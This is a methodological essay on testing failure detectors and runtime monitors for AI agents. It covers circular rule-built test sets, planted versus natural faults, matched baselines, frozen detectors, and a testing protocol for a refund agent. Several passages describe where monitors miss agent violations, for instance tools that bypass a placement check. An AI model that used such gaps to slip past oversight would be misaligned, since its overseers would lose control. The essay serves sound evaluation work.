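Zhao and colleagues also disclose choices and corrections of their own, and even a small one can change a result considerably. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.659 on the whole corpus, about the same as a scanner that combines five keyword rules (0.654). The software had failed to match five of the model's replies to the declared capability names, and had recorded the model as flagging nothing in those configurations. The team now treats the five as abstentions and excludes them. On the remaining configurations, the model leads the scanner by 0.695 to 0.648.

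One of the five configurations is a server with 622 capabilities, and it holds 11.7% of the excess labels in the corpus. The correction is reasonable because the fault was in the scoring software. But in use, a reply that the software can't match also produces no flag, so the old treatment was defensible too. A team that could see the scores when choosing between the two could easily pick the version it preferred.

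The choice of comparison model also affected the result. A separate test involved telling failed runs from successful ones among 376 recorded software-engineering runs. Features that describe how the steps depend on one another raised AUROC by 0.147 over a linear model of run size and event counts. The failed runs in this collection were shorter, and a linear model fits that relation poorly. When the team let the effect of size follow a curve, the features changed AUROC by −0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.026 to +0.015.

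The team added the curved model after seeing the first result, and labels the comparison exploratory. In this case, adding the model counted against features that Zhao had proposed in earlier work. A team less interested in testing its own method could have reported only the first result, +0.147, without saying anything false.

### Baselines with less to go on

A detector can look better than its rivals because the rivals have less information in the test. Kekatos and colleagues compared their monitor with a guardrail that inspects one call at a time. The guardrail could identify the records that contained casualty data but had no access to earlier calls. It let through 67% of the violations and blocked 33% of the lawful runs, while both rates were 0% for the full monitor.

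Kekatos and colleagues designed the violations so that most could be detected only from a combination of steps. A guardrail without the history can't determine whether somebody authorized the release of a record, so it can miss violations or flag permitted releases. The result shows that checking such rules requires the history, but not whether this monitor is better than another one that also has it. They put that comparison outside the scope of their study. They also wrote the guardrail themselves instead of running a published one.

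The missing information can also be training labels. On tau2-bench, the best of Advani's LLM judges reached an AUROC of 0.640, while the trained classifiers reached 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks. The classifiers had learned from labeled runs of the same benchmark, but the judges had only a prompt. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, so they weren't short of facts about the task.

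Without labels from the target domain, the logistic regression scores 0.696, only slightly above the best judge. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different selections of runs. The original comparison is a fair reason to prefer the classifier if a team has already labeled a hundred false successes, but it overstates the classifier's advantage for a team with no labels.

### The conformance-test reply

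A defender of rule-built sets can accept all of this and still argue that the overlap between cases and rules is intended, because the set is a conformance test, which checks a program against its specification. Programmers write unit tests from the same specification as the code, and nobody calls that circular. If a function must never refund more than the eligible amount, a test requests a larger refund and checks that it is rejected. Likewise, a detector meant to enforce *R* should be tested on violations of *R*, and if it misses one, it is broken.

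The reply is right about what such sets are for, and the evacuation study shows their value. In one hand-written violation, the agent opened a data channel without permission. The monitor looked for the permission under the wrong key, but this had no effect because there was no permission to find. The random generator produced lawful runs in which the agent did have permission, and the monitor blocked all 33 of them. The team then fixed the fault, and the 0% false-alarm rate was measured after the fix.

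Kekatos and colleagues also compared part of their monitor with MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules about order and time. They translated the timing rules into six formulas and used both programs to check the eighteen evacuation runs. Both reported violations at the same six points in the logs and nowhere else. This is good evidence that the team's code implements its timing rules correctly.

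The agreement is incomplete evidence even of conformance. Two of the six formulas never fired because no case omitted a clearance or a launch authority. For those two, the comparison shows that neither program raised a false alarm, but it doesn't test whether either would catch a violation. The same team also supplied the rules for both programs, so a misreading of the original policy would appear in both.

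A more serious gap appeared after the rest of the evaluation was complete. Three of the agent's five tools for placing records bypassed the check on where records may go. The designed cases had passed because none of them used those three tools to put a record in a forbidden place. The refund shop would have the same problem if it added a tool for issuing store credit and its detector checked only `issue_refund`. The rule would be correct and every test would pass, but the agent could still issue store credit without an eligibility check.

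A perfect score on a test set built from a detector's rules is evidence that the detector implements those rules for the tools and kinds of violation in the set. The team can also rerun the set after every change to the detector.

A conformance result doesn't support an estimate of how many failures the detector will catch in use, because that depends on *q*. Kekatos and colleagues concede this about their own cases: "a suite designed against a specification will flatter it." Unit tests have the same limit, but programmers don't take a 100% pass rate to mean that the tests will prevent every customer complaint. The mistake is easier to make with detectors because conformance results and estimates of performance in use are both called recall.

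The score also doesn't show that the detector is better than another one. An LLM judge that wasn't given *R* loses points for each of those rules it fails to infer. It gets no credit for being able to catch invented promises, because the set contains none.

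## Safeguards and tests of independence

A detector and its test cases are never fully independent, because both are based on the same written policy. A team can still look for shared elements that inflate the detector's score and remove some of them. The easiest checks examine only the planted cases.

### Five tests for planted faults

Zhao and colleagues set five conditions that planted faults must meet before they accept scores on them as evidence:

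1. Each fault corresponds to a documented way in which agents fail.
2. No baseline can easily find the faults by using only signs of how the builder made the set.
3. Faulted runs resemble clean runs overall, for example in length.
4. The labels don't come from a detector.
5. People confirm that the planted steps are real faults, and the underlying data doesn't rely on guesswork.

The refund agent's runs that lack an eligibility check easily meet the first and fourth conditions. They fail the second if no correct run is equally short, as in the six-case set described earlier.

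Zhao and colleagues applied the tests to two sets of planted faults that they built themselves, together called CatchBench-Gold. The first set starts from 188 successful runs by software-engineering agents. Those runs don't record which earlier steps each step relied on, so the team inferred these links by assuming that a step that touches a file depends on the latest earlier step that touched it. The team then edited the links to plant faults. In 82 runs it redirected a link to an older step on the same file, to imitate a stale read (a state failure). In the other 106 it deleted a link, to imitate a step with no basis for its input (a dependency failure).

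A program could detect the faults using only the linking rule. In a clean run, every link points to the latest earlier step on that file, so the program checked for links that were missing or pointed elsewhere. It found all 188 faults and flagged none of the 188 paired clean runs.

The second set avoids this marker. It uses tau-bench runs, whose tool results contain explicit values such as order numbers. The team changes one value in a call, then recomputes every link from the values in the edited run. It imitates a step with no basis by replacing an identifier with a similar one from another run. For a refund, the equivalent would be a payment on order A-1047 when that number appears nowhere earlier in the run.

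| Test | File-level set | Named-value set |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Documented failure | Pass, although the links are inferred | Undetermined: too few stale reads to judge, and the team tuned the method on the same data |
| 2. No construction-only baseline wins | Fail: one finds every fault | Undetermined: six find almost nothing, but three of them are unproven |
| 3. Planted and clean runs alike | Undetermined: the team set no limit on how much they may differ | Undetermined: the same three baselines are unproven, and the team tuned the method on these checks |
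| 4. Labels independent of detectors | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Human validation | Not met: no human audit, and the links are inferred | Not met: no human audit, and too few stale reads for one |

The six baselines in the second row each look for one possible sign of editing, such as an odd format or a typical position in the run. All six scored close to chance on the missing-basis faults. This is good evidence only if they would have scored higher on a badly made set, so Zhao and colleagues checked by planting known artefacts. Three baselines found them easily. The team hasn't shown this for the other three, including the one that compares the text of the old and new values. That baseline came closest to the limit, and it measures text similarity, which the team had adjusted when it improved the set.

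Stale reads were possible at only 16 places in 6 of the 660 runs. Agents in tau-bench mostly overwrite their own values, while a stale read usually happens when someone else changes the data, such as a colleague who refunds a kettle by hand.

The checks also need a case with a known answer. Zhao and colleagues included a scorer that applies the definition of the missing-basis fault directly, so it should find every instance. In an early version it found none, because the scoring software had removed the planted step from the list of candidates.

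Small edits to content are generally harder to spot than structural ones. *When Failures Propagate*, a 2026 study of agents that answer questions from retrieved documents, notes that replacing a whole document or query can be visible in the trace, whereas a document with one wrong fact still looks relevant.

The fourth test is easier to pass than it sounds. In both sets, the label is the place where the program made its edit, so no detector influenced it. A team that made cases by breaking its own detector's rules would pass for the same reason, even though its choice of faults would be circular. None of the five tests checks who chose the faults.

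### Faults written by someone else

Someone who doesn't know what the detector checks can choose the faults instead. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tried this with a detector that checks tool results. The detector derives properties, which they call outcome contracts, from clean data, for example that a price is always positive or that a response repeats the flight number in the request. When a result violates a contract, the agent receives a warning and a list of alternative tools.

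In a test using faults from ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, the detector flagged 79.6% of the faulty results and 1.39% of the clean ones. The test tasks were new to the detector, but the types of fault may still have matched the types of contract.

In a separate test, the fault author saw only a published taxonomy of silent failures in a production agent system, two files of clean tool results, and the interface for writing a fault. The fault author did not see the contracts or the paper. The fault author supplied eight types of fault, and the team planted them in 80 ToolMaze tasks without changing the detector.

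Detection fell to 46.1% (35 of 76 faults) with one DeepSeek model as the agent and 45.3% (34 of 75) with another. With the first model, the detector caught 25 of 30 faults from the three types it handled best. Those faults mostly broke checks on structured values. It caught 10 of 46 from the other five types, where the wrong content was often part of plausible text.

The warnings also didn't change task completion on the separately written faults, although they had raised it from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models on ToolMaze's own faults. The separately written faults blocked fewer tasks, since agents completed about two-thirds of the tasks without any warning.

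The drop from 80% to 46% doesn't measure the effect of separate authorship alone, because another author might have chosen easier faults. The sample is also small, with 76 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 57% if the cases are independent. Even so, the whole interval is far below 80%, and the earlier test on new tasks had not revealed the problem.

Panthi and Abdelfattah's published result comes from their second run. They discarded the first after an audit found that only 58% of the faults had landed on the intended tool, that warnings about other tools counted as detections, and that the software hadn't recorded what the agent received. They then froze an amended protocol, but they disclose that they already knew the first run's outcomes. They don't report those outcomes, so readers can't tell which way the changes moved the result. The corrections look reasonable, and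 the published figure is unfavorable to the team's own detector, which makes a self-serving amendment less likely.

### Held-out classes and frozen detectors

A team can get some of the same protection by holding out a failure class. For example, it might develop its detector on schema, policy and dependency cases, then score the detector on state cases that nobody on the team has opened. The ToolMaze result suggests that holding out only tasks gives weaker protection.

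A score on a held-out class may underestimate the finished product, because the team will eventually develop it on every class it knows. The score is a better guide to failures that nobody thought of, but it is probably still optimistic, because the held-out class comes from the same taxonomy as the others.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) uses a milder variation to test explanations of failures. Its sibling tasks keep the suspected trigger but change the domain, data or output format. For example, if the refund agent seems to skip eligibility checks when a customer sounds certain, a sibling task could have an equally certain customer ask to cancel a subscription.

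Both methods work only if the team freezes the detector's code, prompts, model version and thresholds before opening the test cases. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's work on AppWorld, completions in a development sample rose from 12 of 18 runs to 15 of 18 with warnings about values of the wrong type. In a later test on new tasks, completions fell from 13 of 16 to 11 of 16 with the warnings. Both changes could easily be due to chance, but a team that had stopped after the first sample would have reported a benefit.

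The program that plants the faults also needs to be frozen. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their named-value method after seeing its results on their own checks, and they say that a future pass would require testing a frozen version on new data.

Freezing the detector means that any bugs in it affect the reported score. If the shop's detector reads dollars as cents, the team has to either publish the bad result or fix the bug and obtain new cases. Once the team has studied the detector's misses on a frozen test set, that set is no longer an independent test of the next version.

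### Outside detectors with the same information

Another team's detector provides an independent comparison, but only if both detectors get the same information. Panthi and Abdelfattah compared their monitor with a reviewer, a second language model that checks each call before it runs. On 80 tasks with two agent models, the monitor raised the task completion rate by 15 percentage points and the reviewer raised it by 3.75. They rebuilt the reviewer with different models from those in the original, and they note that a better-calibrated version could be more accurate.

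The monitor's lead over the reviewer may also come partly from what it told the agent rather than from better detection. In a separate experiment, when the team removed the list of alternative tools from the monitor's warnings, agents did no better than with no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. The reviewer gave generic feedback, apparently without such a list.

For the refund agent, equal information means that both detectors get the same traces, policy, database access and number of labeled examples. Equal effort is harder to arrange, since a team will have spent months on its own detector and perhaps a day on the outside one.

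### Whether a repair carries over

Tests of repairs can also be circular, as when a team changes a prompt until a failure disappears and then reports success on the same case. *How LLM Decision Agents Fail in the Wild* proposes a framework for avoiding this. It defines a failure cell as the smallest realistic configuration that triggers a failure the same way every time. An intervention-transport test then applies a repair tuned on one cell to other cells and records what it makes worse there.

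*Operational Alignment*, which describes the same framework, reports 209,072 decisions by eight frontier models, in matched pairs that differed in one realistic condition. Some standard repairs worked in one configuration and backfired in another. In one case, a reminder of a regulation led to a 62-percentage-point increase in violations of the rule it was meant to reinforce.

The shop could run the same test on its agent. If it adds the instruction "always confirm eligibility" after the agent skips a check on the kettle, it would then rerun the cases of the coffee machine that needs approval, the refusal on day 45, and the timeout of `check_eligibility`. A new detector rule needs the same test, including on clean runs, because a rule that catches one more failure may also flag many correct refunds. The test covers only the cells that somebody has built.

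### Natural failures with human labels

Planted faults are useful for estimating a detector's performance only if scores on them help predict its performance on natural failures. Three public collections indicate roughly how much the two kinds of data differ. All three concern attribution, where the detector is told that a run failed and has to find the step responsible.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of hand-labeled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best of the paper's methods found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Zhao and colleagues later tested newer models on the 126 runs from automatically generated systems. These runs are shorter than the others in the set. GPT-5.5 found the step in 45% of them, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in repeated tests.

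*Who&When Pro* uses planted failures. Its program exactly replays the first part of a successful run and only then injects an error.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) returned to natural failures, in much longer runs from tasks such as programming, travel planning and web browsing. It also compared all three collections by size and run length.

| Collection | Failures | Runs | Runs reviewed by people | Average steps |
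|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 184 | 184 | 22.2 |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 12,326 | 100 | 7.5 |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 1,140 | 1,140 | 156.3 |

Planting failures makes it easier to build a large set, but the runs are short. The collections count steps differently, so their average lengths are only roughly comparable. A large set can also provide less independent evidence than its size suggests if many cases come from the same original run. Zhao and colleagues left Who&When Pro out of CatchBench partly because its documentation doesn't identify which cases share an original run, so they couldn't treat the cases as independent.

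Natural labels can also be unreliable. In LongRCA Bench, 294 runs had more than one annotator, and pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart, so a single annotator's label would have been a poor standard for these runs. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs in its final check.

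Some of the disagreement arises because the question can have two valid answers, the origin and the decisive step that Wang and colleagues compared. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines several annotations and allows more than one failure-inducing step.

Natural data can also contain shortcuts. In LongRCA Bench, always blaming the role most often at fault in each source is right 40.3% of the time, while the best of the five existing methods is right 27.5% of the time. The shortcut isn't a usable detector because it uses frequencies from the test data, but it shows that the second admissibility test is worth running on natural sets too.

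### Detectors scored on both kinds

The best evidence would come from scoring many detectors on both planted and natural failures from the same agent. The published results are more limited.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested a method that uses a language model's internal activations to find the step responsible for a failure. ReCast named the right step more often than its competitors on all four collections tested, including Who&When and Who&When Pro, so it ranked first on both planted and natural failures. This result concerns only the top rank and comes from the team that built ReCast. It doesn't show that scores were similar on the two kinds of failure.

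*AgenTracer* used replayed and injected faults to train a small model, which beat Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4-Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. Training on Kong and colleagues' Aegis runs gave a similar benefit. A model can evidently learn something about natural faults from planted ones. But planted faults that are useful for training don't necessarily make a good test, because a model can learn from examples even when their difficulty and proportions are unrealistic.

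The CatchBench results are less encouraging. On the file-level planted set, the best method ranked the faulty step first in 31% of runs, almost ten times the chance rate of 3%. On Who&When, the best method that used only the structure of a run did so in 21%, against a chance rate of 12%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the methods and runs differed and the planted set had failed the second admissibility test, but they show that a planted score can look strong when the corresponding natural result is modest.

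Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran their monitor on recorded responses from 427 public tools, without planting any faults. It flagged 0.80% of the responses it hadn't learned from. Most flags were for unexpected or missing fields. The checks on values and relations, which mattered most in the studies with planted faults, rarely fired. Nobody labeled all the responses, so the monitor's recall on natural faults is unknown.

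Scores on one set of natural failures don't predict scores on another well either. With the same language model, five existing attribution methods found the exact step that caused the failure in 30.4–36.4% of Who&When runs but only 2.8–13.2% of LongRCA runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues caution that the two sets differ in their tasks as well as in the length of their runs. A shop whose refund runs take four calls therefore can't use either set's scores to estimate how accurate a method will be on its own runs.

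### Evidence from software testing

Software engineers have studied the same question for longer. They often judge a program's tests by how many mutants the tests catch. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change made automatically, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Deleting one call from a refund trace is a similar edit.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with real faults and hand-planted faults. Tests caught mutants about as easily as real faults, but hand-planted faults were harder to catch. Only one of the eight programs had real faults, so the comparison with real faults rests on a single program.

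*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults from five open-source programs and found that test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after controlling for how much of the code the tests ran. For 73% of the real faults, a test that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants of the common kinds. For 17%, no suitable mutant existed, often because the fix required a different algorithm or removed code.

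In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues argued that much of this correlation came from the size of the test suites, since larger suites kill more mutants and find more faults. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was weak. The suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than random suites. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) argued that size isn't a confounder and that researchers shouldn't control for it in that way.

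Catching more planted faults is a reasonable goal when improving a failure detector for agents, but the percentage it catches is a weak predictor of the percentage of natural failures it will catch. This conclusion comes from research on program faults and may not fully apply to agents, because a faulty program is a fixed text that researchers can run again with any test, whereas an agent may react differently to the same fault each time.

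### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Main cost | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Five admissibility tests | Baselines, proof that they work, and human readers | The faults may still match the detector's rules |
| Separate author | A second person and strict control of information | Both sides start from the same policy, and the author's sources have gaps |
| Held-out class | Fewer cases for development | The class comes from a taxonomy the team already knows |
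| Frozen detector | Known bugs stay in the score | Repeated use turns the test set into development data |
| Outside detectors | Time to adapt and run them | The home detector has had more tuning |
| Testing repairs on other cells | Many more runs | Nobody tests the cells that nobody built |
| Natural failures | Many hours of reading | Labels are uncertain, and rare failures are missing |

Separate authorship and natural failures give the most protection for the effort they take, because they affect which failures the test set contains. Without them, a team could apply every other safeguard and still build a set that only tests its own rules.

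### A protocol for the refund agent

The shop could combine the safeguards as follows.

1. The detector team develops on schema, policy and dependency cases. State and multi-step cases stay sealed.
2. A colleague from customer support, who knows the complaints, writes the test cases. The colleague gets the tool definitions, the four refund rules, a few clean traces and a script for making edits, but not the detector's rules or earlier results.
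3. The colleague makes ten cases for each of the five failing classes and ten for failures outside them, such as invented promises. The scripts also produce 300 correct runs, which include harmless edits and short refusals.
4. Someone outside the detector team runs simple baselines on the set. One counts calls, one reads the refund number, one checks how amounts are written, and one always guesses the most common faulty step. To prove that each baseline works, this person first tries it on a copy with an obvious artefact. If a baseline beats chance on the real set, the colleague repairs the cases.
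5. Two people read a mixed sample of 40 runs without labels and mark any failures. The colleague corrects or removes the cases they reject. Nobody has run the detector on the set yet, so nobody can selectively remove its misses.
6. The team freezes its detector and writes down how it will score the results. It then runs that detector and at least one outside detector once, with the same traces, policy, labeled examples and read-only access to the database.
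7. Two people label 500 random runs from the shop's real traffic, without seeing any flags. The frozen detector then processes the same runs, with a database snapshot from the time of each run.
8. The team reports every group of cases separately and lists any change it made after step 6. It reruns the whole set whenever it repairs the agent or adds a detector rule.

The seventh step takes the most work. At five minutes a run, the two readers need about 83 hours in total. If 2% of runs fail, they will find around ten failures.

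Suppose the results look like this:

| Failing cases | Caught |
|---|---|
| The detector team's own rule violations | 50 of 50 |
| Separately written cases, familiar classes | 26 of 30 |
| Separately written cases, sealed classes and failures outside the taxonomy | 14 of 30 |
| Natural failures | 6 of 10 |

The detector implements its rules correctly and does fairly well on another person's versions of familiar failures. Most of its misses are in the third row, so the team should look there first and check whether the detector used its database access. The best estimate of recall in the shop is 0.6, with a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to choose between two similar detectors, but it rules out the first row's 1.0 as a forecast. The team could narrow it by labeling another 500 runs, but not by adding more rule violations to the first row.
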